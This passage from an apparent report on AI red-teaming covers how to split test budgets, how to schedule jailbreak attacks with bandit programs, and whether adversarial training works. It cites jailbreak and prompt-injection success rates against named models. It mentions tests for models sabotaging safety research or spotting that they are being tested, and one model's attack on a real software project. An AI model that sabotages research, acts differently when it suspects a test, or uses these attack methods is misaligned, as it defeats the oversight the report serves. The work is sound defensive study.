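Some of these problems come from invented test cases, so one remedy is to use real ones. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past usage or from a small trial release. Such queries have the wording and variety of real requests and fewer signs of being staged. Angell and colleagues propose modeling what ordinary users type, which would supply the missing $p(c)$ in the failure-rate formula.

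But real usage contains very few critical moments. By the rule of three, a million queries without a failure in a trial release can't rule out 3,000 failures a day when the system handles a billion queries a day. Usage also changes after release, as people discover what a new model can do.

Old records are harder to reuse to test agents, because an agent's actions determine what happens next. If an old agent asked for confirmation before deleting a file and the new one deletes it immediately, the rest of the recording no longer applies. A simulator then has to supply the tool results, and if it does this poorly, the agent may be able to tell that it is being tested.

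To make simulations more convincing, AISI built a tool that imitates realistic deployment settings on top of Petri, an open-source program for testing models (UK AISI). *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which four models worked as research assistants inside a simulated AI laboratory. The researchers looked for sabotage of safety research and checked whether the models could tell a test from real use. A low sabotage rate is much more reassuring if the model couldn't tell it was being tested.

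AISI's replay suggests a way to combine records of real use with simulated danger. A developer could take recordings of ordinary use, stop each one just before an irreversible action such as a payment, and simulate only what follows. The developer could then estimate a failure rate by weighting the results by how often such moments occur in the recordings. Because the simulated part would be short, the model would have fewer signs that it was being tested. This method would still miss dangerous situations that never arose in the recordings.

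Developers can also keep measuring after release. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability among live queries and forecasting how much longer a model can run at low risk. A query with a 5% chance of a harmful answer would serve as a warning even if the actual answer was harmless. The queries would come from real users, and each forecast would only have to reach a little further ahead. But estimating elicitation probabilities for live queries takes a lot of compute when it requires generating many answers to each one.

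## How should a red-teaming budget be divided?

A red-teaming budget pays for a limited number of tests, so a developer has to decide which kinds of use to test most. The best division depends on the purpose of the tests. Suppose a system's use falls into three groups, and a test costs the same in each.

| | Routine | Sensitive | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 95% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
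| Cost of a failure | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share of all failures in use | 62% | 32% | 6% |
| Share of expected harm | 0.9% | 4.6% | 94.5% |

A tester who wants to see one failure as soon as possible should run every test in the dangerous group, where finding the first failure takes 100 tests on average. Naive sampling would take about 6,500. Only the failure rate matters for this purpose, so the group that fails most often would be the best choice even if its failures were harmless.

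Another tester may want at least one failure from every group, perhaps because each group needs a different repair. Testing each group until it fails takes 11,100 tests on average. About 10,000 of them go to the routine group because its failures are the rarest, yet that group causes less than 1% of the harm.

Someone who wants to estimate the total expected harm needs yet another division.

| Aim | Routine | Sensitive | Dangerous |
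|---|---|---|---|
| See one failure quickly | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| See a failure in every group | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Estimate the expected harm | 8% | 12% | 80% |

### Neyman allocation

The last row comes from a formula that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. Let $w_h$ be group $h$'s share of use, $c_h$ the cost of a failure there, and $\sigma_h$ the standard deviation of a test's outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the failure rate is $p_h$, then $\sigma_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. With $n_h$ tests in each group, the variance of the estimated harm is

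$$V = \sum_h \frac{(w_h c_h \sigma_h)^2}{n_h}.$$

One more test in group $h$ lowers the variance by about $(w_h c_h \sigma_h)^2/n_h^2$. If each test there costs $k_h$, the reduction per unit of money is that amount divided by $k_h$. In the best division, this figure is the same for every group, since otherwise the tester could gain by moving money from one group to another. Solving for $n_h$ gives

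$$n_h \propto \frac{w_h\, c_h\, \sigma_h}{\sqrt{k_h}}.$$

In the example, share of use times cost is 0.95 for the routine group, 0.49 for the sensitive group and 1 for the dangerous group. The standard deviations are about 0.010, 0.032 and 0.099. Multiplying each group's two figures gives 0.0095, 0.0155 and 0.0995, so the dangerous group gets about 80% of the tests, although it makes up only 0.1% of use. For rare failures, $\sigma_h$ is almost exactly $\sqrt{p_h}$, so this is the same square-root rule that gives the best proposal distribution for importance sampling.

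Estimating the harm with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 13,800 tests under this division, about 27,400 under an equal split between the groups, and 8.9 million under naive sampling. Most of the gain therefore comes from testing the dangerous group heavily, and the exact proportions matter much less. When all tests cost the same, an equal split among three groups never needs more than three times as many tests as the best division.

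If testing a dangerous case requires an expert, making the test 100 times as expensive, the dangerous group's share of the tests falls to 28%, but those tests take up 98% of the money. High stakes alone don't justify giving a group this much of the budget. If the routine group failed once in 100 tests and the dangerous group once in 10,000, the routine group would get 79% of the tests and the dangerous group 8%.

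Experiments with real language models show much smaller gains. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), the mean squared error was about 84% of the error under uniform sampling. Just sorting the questions into groups and testing each group equally brought it down to 91%. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) reports reductions of 3% and 7% for two models on one dataset of human preferences, and explains why the same rule can also do harm. The gains are probably small because these studies estimate average scores, in which every error counts the same. The large gain in the example depends on stakes that differ by a factor of 1,000.

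### What a wrong guess costs

The formula requires stakes and failure rates that the tester may not know. This table shows how many tests it takes to reach the same precision when the tester is wrong about the dangerous group.

| Tester's belief | Share of tests for the dangerous group | Tests needed, compared with the best division |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 1 |
| A failure costs 10 instead of 1,000 | 4% | 17 times as many |
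| A failure costs 100,000 | 99.7% | 17 times as many |
| The group fails 1 time in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100 | 29% | 2.3 times as many |
| All three groups fail equally often | 41% | 1.7 times as many |

A hundredfold error in the failure rate does much less damage than a hundredfold error in the stakes, because the formula uses the square root of the failure rate. Exaggerating one group's stakes is as wasteful as understating them, because it leaves the other groups almost untested.

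The figures for wrong stakes apply only if someone corrects the mistake before calculating the harm. If nobody does, a tester who puts the harm of a dangerous failure at 10 will estimate the total harm at about a fifteenth of its true value, and more tests won't correct the estimate. A tester with limited planning time should therefore spend it on estimating the stakes. In the last row, a tester who knows the stakes and the shares of use, but nothing about the failure rates, can still come close to the best division.

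### Pilot rounds

When failures are rare, running a small pilot in every group to estimate the failure rates for the formula can be worse than running no pilot. A pilot with 100 tests per group has a 37% chance of finding no failures in the dangerous group. That group's estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the formula allocates it no further tests.

Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, studied this problem in experiments that compare a treatment with a control. Yamin simulated nine designs based on four real field experiments. Using the formula directly after a pilot of 30 observations produced an infinite average loss of precision in six of the nine, because after some pilots the formula gave one group no observations.

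Cai and Rafi (2022) showed in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* that an even split can be better than Neyman allocation after a small pilot, especially when outcomes are heavy-tailed. Rare failures are an extreme case. Kurtosis, a common measure of heavy tails, is 3 for a bell curve and about 98 for a failure that occurs once in 100 tests.

Yamin's remedy is to calculate a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and apply the formula to the midpoints. When the pilot is uninformative, the intervals are wide and similar, so the division stays close to even. In the simulations, this rule's average loss never exceeded that of an even split by more than 0.09 percentage points.

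Yamin also suggests a pilot of roughly $n^{2/3}$ observations out of $n$, or about 100 out of 1,000. For the 13,800 tests in the example, the pilot would be about 575 tests, or 192 per group, which leaves a 15% chance of seeing no failure in the dangerous group. The suggestion comes from a general analysis of two-group experiments, and a red team looking for rare failures would need a larger pilot or a safeguard against estimates of zero.

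One safeguard is to use an upper bound on the failure rate. After 100 tests without a failure, the rule of three gives a bound of about 3%, which the tester can use in the formula instead of zero. If all three groups pass their pilots, the dangerous group still gets 41% of the remaining tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a similar safeguard, with a minimum number of labels for every group and a minimum value for the estimated variance.

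A tester can also keep learning how much each group varies as testing proceeds. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) describes a program that draws a plausible standard deviation for each group before every test, then tests the group where the drawn values imply the largest reduction in variance. The draws vary widely for a group with few tests, so the program sooner or later returns to it. On a collection of online comments, the method's error was within about 8% of what a tester who knew the true standard deviations would achieve, and its mean squared error was 7% to 14% lower than with an equal split. Rules that relied on estimates from a small pilot sometimes did more than ten times worse.

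### Choosing the next attack

Red teams also have to divide their effort between methods of attack. Programs that do this often treat it as a bandit problem, in which each attack is an option with an unknown success rate. They have to balance trying unfamiliar attacks, to learn how well they work, against repeating successful ones to get more successes.

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares ways of ordering 30 known jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse). The tester had five attempts per harmful request. The simplest schedule ranked the jailbreaks by their past success rates. Others added advice from a language model, feedback from earlier requests in the same test, or both. The table gives the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded against GPT-5.2.

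| Information used for the ranking | No defence | With the Llama Guard filter |
|---|---|---|
| Past success rates | 77% | 19% |
| Past rates and feedback | 78% | 25% |
| Past rates and a language model's advice | 79% | 28% |
| All three | 80% | 35% |

The filter made the old ranking obsolete. The jailbreak that had ranked first dropped out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the most effective. With the filter in place, even the best schedule reached only 35%, so the outdated ranking accounts for at least 16 points of the 58-point fall from 77% to 19%. Much of the rest probably came from the filter blocking jailbreaks.

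With the filter in place, asking a language model for planning advice took about 11,800 tokens per request, slightly more than the attacks themselves, although about 90% of the planning tokens came from a cache. Without past success rates, trying attacks in a random order succeeded for 19% of requests against the undefended GPT-5.2. Learning from feedback alone raised this to 64%, so a red team facing a new system can do fairly well without old data.

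In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) trained ten versions of a small attacking model, each specialised in one style, such as slang, role play or historical scenarios. A bandit program chose among them based on the target's earlier responses. With ten attempts per request, Red-Bandit's best version succeeded against GPT-4o 93% of the time, compared with 82% for the strongest earlier method. With a single attempt, it succeeded only 30% of the time, compared with 48% for the earlier method, because a program that has to explore wastes some of its first attempts.

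These rates may be too high, because Ziakas and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. Ten attempts on Llama 2 7B succeeded 99% of the time by this test. The figure was about 66% on another set of requests, where a trained classifier judged the answers.

Both studies reward the program for any success, regardless of how much harm it would do. Suppose one attack gets a model to write an insult in half of attempts, with a harm of 1, and another gets it to leak a password in one of every 100 attempts, with a harm of 1,000. The average harm per attempt is 0.5 for the insults and 10 for the leaks, but a program rewarded for the number of successes will soon spend nearly all its attempts on insults. Multiplying each reward by the harm of the failure would favor the leaks, but the program would learn more slowly because leaks are rare.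 Even 100 attempts at the second attack would have a 37% chance of producing none.

### Judging effort and the choice of attacker

A budget also has to cover judging answers. An automatic judge may score the same answer differently each time, so testers often ask it several times and average the scores. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, ask more often about answers whose scores vary a lot. They want to minimize the largest error in any answer's average score, so they allocate judgements in proportion to the variance instead of the standard deviation. This makes $\sigma_i^2/n_i$, the squared standard error of the average, equal for every answer.

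The method needed almost half as many judgements as the nearest practical alternatives to reach the same worst error. However, it assigns as many judgements to a harmless essay as to instructions for a weapon if the judge's verdicts vary equally on both. A safety team could multiply the standard deviation for each answer by how much is at stake, which would concentrate judgements on doubtful answers that might do serious harm.

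Jones and colleagues tested whether a small trial can show which model a red team should use to write its attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote better queries than Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the researchers assumed it was 10 to 100 times as expensive. The red team collected 100 to 1,000 queries from each model and used extreme-value forecasts to predict which one would find the most dangerous query in a full search with a fixed budget.

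Over 223 combinations of trial size, budget and price, the forecast picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' best queries differed in elicitation probability by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. A wrong choice matters most in those cases, so the forecast is more useful than its overall accuracy suggests. In one example, it correctly favoured Haiku, because having ten times as many queries outweighed their lower quality.

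However, the experiment's budget excluded the cost of the trial. With a 50-fold difference in price, 1,000 trial queries from Sonnet cost as much as 50,000 from Haiku, which was one of the budgets for the entire search. A red team with that budget would do better to skip the trial and use the queries it had paid for. The experiment also didn't weight failures by severity, though all its targets were instructions for making dangerous substances.

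### What developers disclose

Public figures on red-teaming effort are scarce. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on a range of harmful requests instead of just one. The total doesn't show how OpenAI divided the hours between subjects, or how many hours people spent on testing.

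OpenAI chooses which subjects to test partly by how severe the harm could be. It designed the safeguards for GPT-5.6 around the steps an attacker would need to complete to cause severe harm in biology or cybersecurity. In July 2026, it doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000, in a programme limited to biological risks (OpenAI, 2026). The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) has separate sections for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with tests for the company's "High" and "Critical" levels of capability.

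According to OpenAI, specialists from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later red-teamed the released version for security weaknesses. OpenAI describes the team's expertise and what it was looking for, which helps readers understand the team's priorities but not judge how much effort went into them.

Choosing subjects by severity alone is cruder than Neyman allocation, which also accounts for how often failures occur and how common each kind of use is. But it is partly justified for deliberate misuse. Attackers can send as many dangerous requests as they like, so the current share of use is a poor guide. A universal jailbreak could also raise the failure rate across an entire subject from 1% to nearly 100%.

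### A reserve for cases nobody selected

All these methods concentrate on groups, attacks or subjects that somebody has already listed. A failure that isn't on the list has no estimated stakes or past success rate, so these methods assign it no tests. For instance, Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project was discovered during a cybersecurity exercise, not during a test for that behaviour.

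Programs that learn from success can make this problem worse by returning to weaknesses they have already found. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier adaptive attackers found only a narrow range of failures. The paper's program combines about 50,000 harmful requests with about 13,000 tactics. Choosing one request and two tactics gives over 8 trillion possible instructions, so no red team could try them all.

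Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 attacks on Llama-3-70B with each of three methods. Random combinations succeeded 876 times, a bandit that explored widely 1,552 times, and a bandit that concentrated on proven combinations 4,500 times. Exploring widely thus produced about two thirds fewer successes than concentrating. That loss may be acceptable if the extra successes are variations on one weakness that a developer could fix once. The researchers measured variety by counting the different requests that the bandit used and comparing the wording of the attacks. Neither measure shows how many separate faults the attacks exposed.

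A red team can protect itself by reserving part of the budget for cases drawn at random from real use, without using categories, predictors or bandits to choose them. Reserving 10% of the 13,800 tests would raise the relative standard error of the harm estimate only from 10% to about 10.5%. If an unlisted situation made up 1% of use and failed one time in ten, the reserved tests would have a 75% chance of including at least one such failure.

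If the unlisted situation made up only one case in 100,000, the reserve would have a 1.4% chance of containing it at all. Finding such failures requires people who are free to ignore the list, including outsiders with different experience, or programs that look for cases unlike any already tested. These results can't be used to estimate the failure rate, because nobody knows how likely the testers were to choose each case. But the developer can add a new failure to the list and measure its frequency separately.

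The right size for the reserve depends on how incomplete the list is, which nobody can calculate in advance. Hesterberg's range for importance sampling, in which 10% to 50% of cases come from the true distribution, is a reasonable starting point. A developer testing its first agent that can make payments should probably use a figure near the top of that range, while one testing a small update to a familiar system needs less.

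## Does repairing the failures found make a system safer?

A red team that finds a failure usually passes it to the developer, who tries to repair it. The standard repair is adversarial training, in which the developer adds the failures to the training data with the correct responses and trains the system again, often for several rounds. Repairs can help much more with accidents than with attacks. Suppose a system has ten faults that each cause the same number of accidents. Repairing nine of them prevents 90% of the accidents, but an attacker who finds the tenth can use it every time. Protection against attackers therefore depends on how hard the remaining faults are to find.

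### Injuries in stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured both how often their system failed on ordinary inputs and how hard it was to find a new failure. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they used a language model continuing a story with a sentence in which a character gets hurt. A second model, the classifier, had to block such sentences.

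1. They trained the classifier on about 166,000 story excerpts that people had labelled.
2. They paid contractors to write injuries that the classifier would miss, and retrained it on about 1,500 of these attempts.
3. They had the language model GPT-3 reword the attempts, and added about 12,500 rewordings that got past the classifier.
4. They gave the contractors a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, and added another 4,900 attempts.

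| | Before the repairs | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary continuations | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a new failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a new failure, without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Failures became about twice as hard to find, while the ordinary failure rate didn't visibly change. But with two misses, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test could easily have failed to detect a halving of that rate. Much of the classifier's reliability came from a strict threshold, which blocked any sentence the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of describing an injury. The threshold also blocked about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but readers liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones.

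In a retrospective, Redwood Research said that its original announcement had been too positive. One researcher had needed only about 40 minutes to get the repaired classifier to accept a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. Redwood suspected that the classifier had mostly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples. Most of those examples were borderline, because the contractors' task was to get the classifier's score as low as possible while still describing an injury. The classifier was therefore trained on few blatant injuries that an attacker had disguised.

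### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on KataGo, a program far stronger than any human Go player. The researchers trained an adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. When KataGo played without search (looking ahead), the first adversary won 99.9% of games by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result.

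Repeating the attack produced a new adversary that exploited a different weakness in KataGo. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This worked in over 97% of games even when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, although amateurs could beat the adversary.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against the ring attack. The win rates below come from games with different amounts of search, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

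| Defence | Wins for earlier adversaries | Wins for a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from positions that show the attack | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A few per cent | 90% |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

The new adversaries in the first two rows took 8% and 26% as much computation as the programs they beat. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations equally easy to defend against, but KataGo seems to have learned particular shapes instead of the general idea.

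The repairs still made attacks harder. One adversary, trained from an early starting point against the program from the nine rounds, won 81% of games when the program made 512 search steps per move but 4% when it made 4,096. The original adversary had beaten the unrepaired KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 steps.

### Protecting important states more strongly

For systems that make a series of decisions, developers can train the system and a learned adversary in turn, but this roughly doubles the computation. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, proposed a method without a separate adversary, called worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning, or WocaR-RL. It trains a network to estimate the return under the worst possible attack:

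$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Big].$$

Here $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions that an attacker could make the system take in the next state $s'$ with a perturbation of limited size. Training favours actions with a high worst-case return, so the system learns to avoid states where one forced error would be disastrous. For example, a robot that can walk home either past a bomb or around it will take the longer route around it.

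The method also penalises the policy $\pi$ for changing its action when someone perturbs the observation, and the penalty is heavier in important states:

$$w(s)\,\max_{\|\tilde s - s\| \le \epsilon} \text{Dist}\big(\pi(s), \pi(\tilde s)\big), \qquad w(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

The weight $w(s)$ is the action-value gap that Grushin and colleagues used to measure criticality, so a terrible action that the system would never take can inflate it too.

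In the Atari game BankHeist, the strongest attack reduced an ordinary system's score from 1,308 to 102. WocaR-RL scored 1,220 without an attack and 754 under attack, while two earlier defences scored about 500 under attack. When Liang and colleagues removed the weights, the system was less robust on a simulated running robot.

A much tougher test gave the opposite ranking. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) ran 2,328 learned attackers against each defence, compared with 30 to 200 in earlier studies. WocaR-RL had the lowest worst-case score of six methods on all three simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, its score fell from 5,666 without an attack to −89 under the strongest one, while a simpler method that protects every state equally still scored 3,796.

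Andam and colleagues' results don't settle whether extra protection for important states works, because they seem to have tested WocaR-RL without the penalty that the importance weights multiply. They also report that the original published code doesn't include the weights at all. Still, protecting against random failures may be a poor substitute. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an attacker removed some of a game player's options. Training with randomly removed options helped modestly in one version and not at all in another. The paper suggests protecting the most valuable states instead, but doesn't test this.

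### Why repaired failures can't measure the failure rate

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 cases from ordinary use and the system fails on 100 of them, a failure rate of 1%. The developer then trains the system on those 100 until it passes them all. If it learns nothing except those exact cases, its failure rate in use is still about 1%. But the same 10,000 cases now produce no failures, and the rule of three would put the rate below 0.03%. The rule doesn't apply here because it is valid only if the test cases had no influence on the system, and the developer trained the system on the ones it failed.

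A fresh sample of 10,000 cases would show about 100 failures and correct the mistake. Importance sampling also needs new draws after a repair, and preferably a new predictor. A predictor trained on old failures will keep sending tests to situations the developer has already repaired, so the estimate gets noisier but remains unbiased.

For attacks, the equivalent of a fresh sample is a fresh search, which measures how much effort it takes to find a new failure rather than the failure rate. Holding out some of the failures that one red team found is a weak check, because they may share a style that the system has learned to recognise. A better check is to hold out an entire method of attack, or a group of people whose results the developer never uses for training. The Go program from the nine rounds lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries in its training, but it lost 81% to a separately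 trained adversary, which gives a much better idea of how vulnerable it was.

Published defences for language models have had the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 of them, including some trained on known attacks. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Andam and colleagues explain that a fixed set of attackers is misleading because the settings that produced the strongest attackers against one defence often failed against another.

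A held-out test also becomes less reliable if developers use it to choose between repairs. Suppose 20 candidate repairs all leave a failure rate of 1%, and the developer tries each on 300 fresh cases. There is a 63% chance that at least one repair passes every case, which would make it look much safer than it is. To measure the system it finally releases, the developer needs another sample that nobody has used for any decision. Even then, finding no failures in a fresh search gives only partial assurance, since red-teaming regularly misses failures before release, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes.

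### Do repairs move failures elsewhere?

One way to tell whether a repair created a new fault or left an old one in place is to run each new attack on the old version of the system. If the attack works only on the repaired version, the repair created the fault. Ziegler and colleagues ran this test and found that the attacks on their final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. In Go, the last adversary of the nine rounds beat every earlier version of the program. Both results suggest that the repairs mostly exposed old faults rather than creating new ones.

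Recent work on language models also suggests that repair reduces failures overall. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking model and a defending model together, then tried three established attack methods on the defender. The attacks' success rates fell from 45% to 7%, from 49% to 10% and from 62% to 25%. These methods adapt to the model they attack, so the result is stronger evidence than a retest on old prompts would be.

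The best evidence for the opposite view comes from a pilot experiment in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small language-model agent on injections from an automated attacker. For types of injection the agent hadn't trained on, the attacks' average success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. The rate for one of these types rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, but that rise is small enough to be chance. The training more clearly made the agent less useful, since it completed 49.5% of its tasks when not under attack, down from 61.9%.

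Training the agent to check that each action followed from the user's request lowered the average success rate of unfamiliar injections to 4.2% and recovered some of the lost usefulness. He et al. also rewarded the attacker for variety. Over five phases of training, the success rate of an unfamiliar attack fell from 50% to 20% with this reward and rose from 20% to 25% without it. The two runs ended only five points apart, so the benefit of rewarding variety is uncertain.

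More often, a repair doesn't protect against attacks that look different. In *Antares-Smaug* (2026), training a model on one type of inserted sentence protected it almost as well against other types, but training on scrambled characters reduced the success of that same attack by only 5.8 percentage points. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that training against swapped words doesn't reliably protect against inserted content.

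Even a repair that introduces no new faults can move attacks elsewhere. If an attacker can force an error costing £10,000 in one state or £6,000 in another, making the first state completely safe reduces the most harm the attacker can cause by only 40%, because the attacker can switch to the second. The repair keeps its full benefit against accidents, since nobody is redirecting those errors.

### Changing the situation instead

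Adversarial training mainly lowers the chance of an error. A developer can also change the situation so that the system rarely faces a dangerous choice, or so that a wrong choice does less damage.

In Go, for example, the rule against early passing made the passing trick impossible, whatever the network had learned. It weakened KataGo only slightly, with the restricted version winning 456 of 1,000 games against the original. But it did nothing to stop the ring attack, which didn't depend on passing.

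For an agent that handles files and money, the options include:

| Change | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Make the action reversible | Deleted files stay in a bin for 30 days | Storage, and private data that remains for longer |
| Limit the damage | The agent can't pay more than £100 at once | A person has to make larger payments |
| Slow the action down | Payments leave after an hour | Urgent payments arrive late |
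| Require approval | A person confirms each payment | Staff time and interruptions |

These changes can reduce losses more than a good repair does. Agent B in the earlier example lost an average of £250.50 per attempted attack, nearly all of it through payments of £5,000. Halving its error rate would reduce this to about £125. A reviewer who stopped 90% of the bad payments would reduce it to £25.50. A £100 limit on each payment would reduce it to £5.50 if each successful attack produced only one payment.

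If an agent makes 10,000 payments a day and a person spends 30 seconds approving each one, approval takes 83 hours, or the full working day of about ten people. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, the team will see about one a day, and people who approve thousands of correct payments in a row are likely to stop looking closely. Reviewers also need to see the user's original request and the recipient's account details, because a summary written by the agent may repeat whatever the attacker planted.

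Asking for approval only before irreversible actions limits the number of checks but misses harm that builds up gradually. The safety-margin results from Atari games don't establish how many losses this selective supervision would prevent. Delaying an action helps only if a person or a monitor examines it before the delay ends.

Another option is to settle the agent's plan before it reads anything an attacker could have written. He and colleagues describe systems of this kind, in which outside text can't redirect the agent. This makes the agent less flexible, because it can't plan in advance for a request such as "do whatever the client's email asks".

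Some critical moments leave no time for a person to approve the system's action. A driverless car can't ask anyone before it brakes, but it can approach a junction more slowly. Halving its speed cuts the braking distance to about a quarter and doubles the time the approach takes.

Changes like these need new tests too, because an agent or an attacker may find a way round them. An agent that can't send £5,000 in one payment might send 50 payments of £100, so the developer would also have to limit the daily total.
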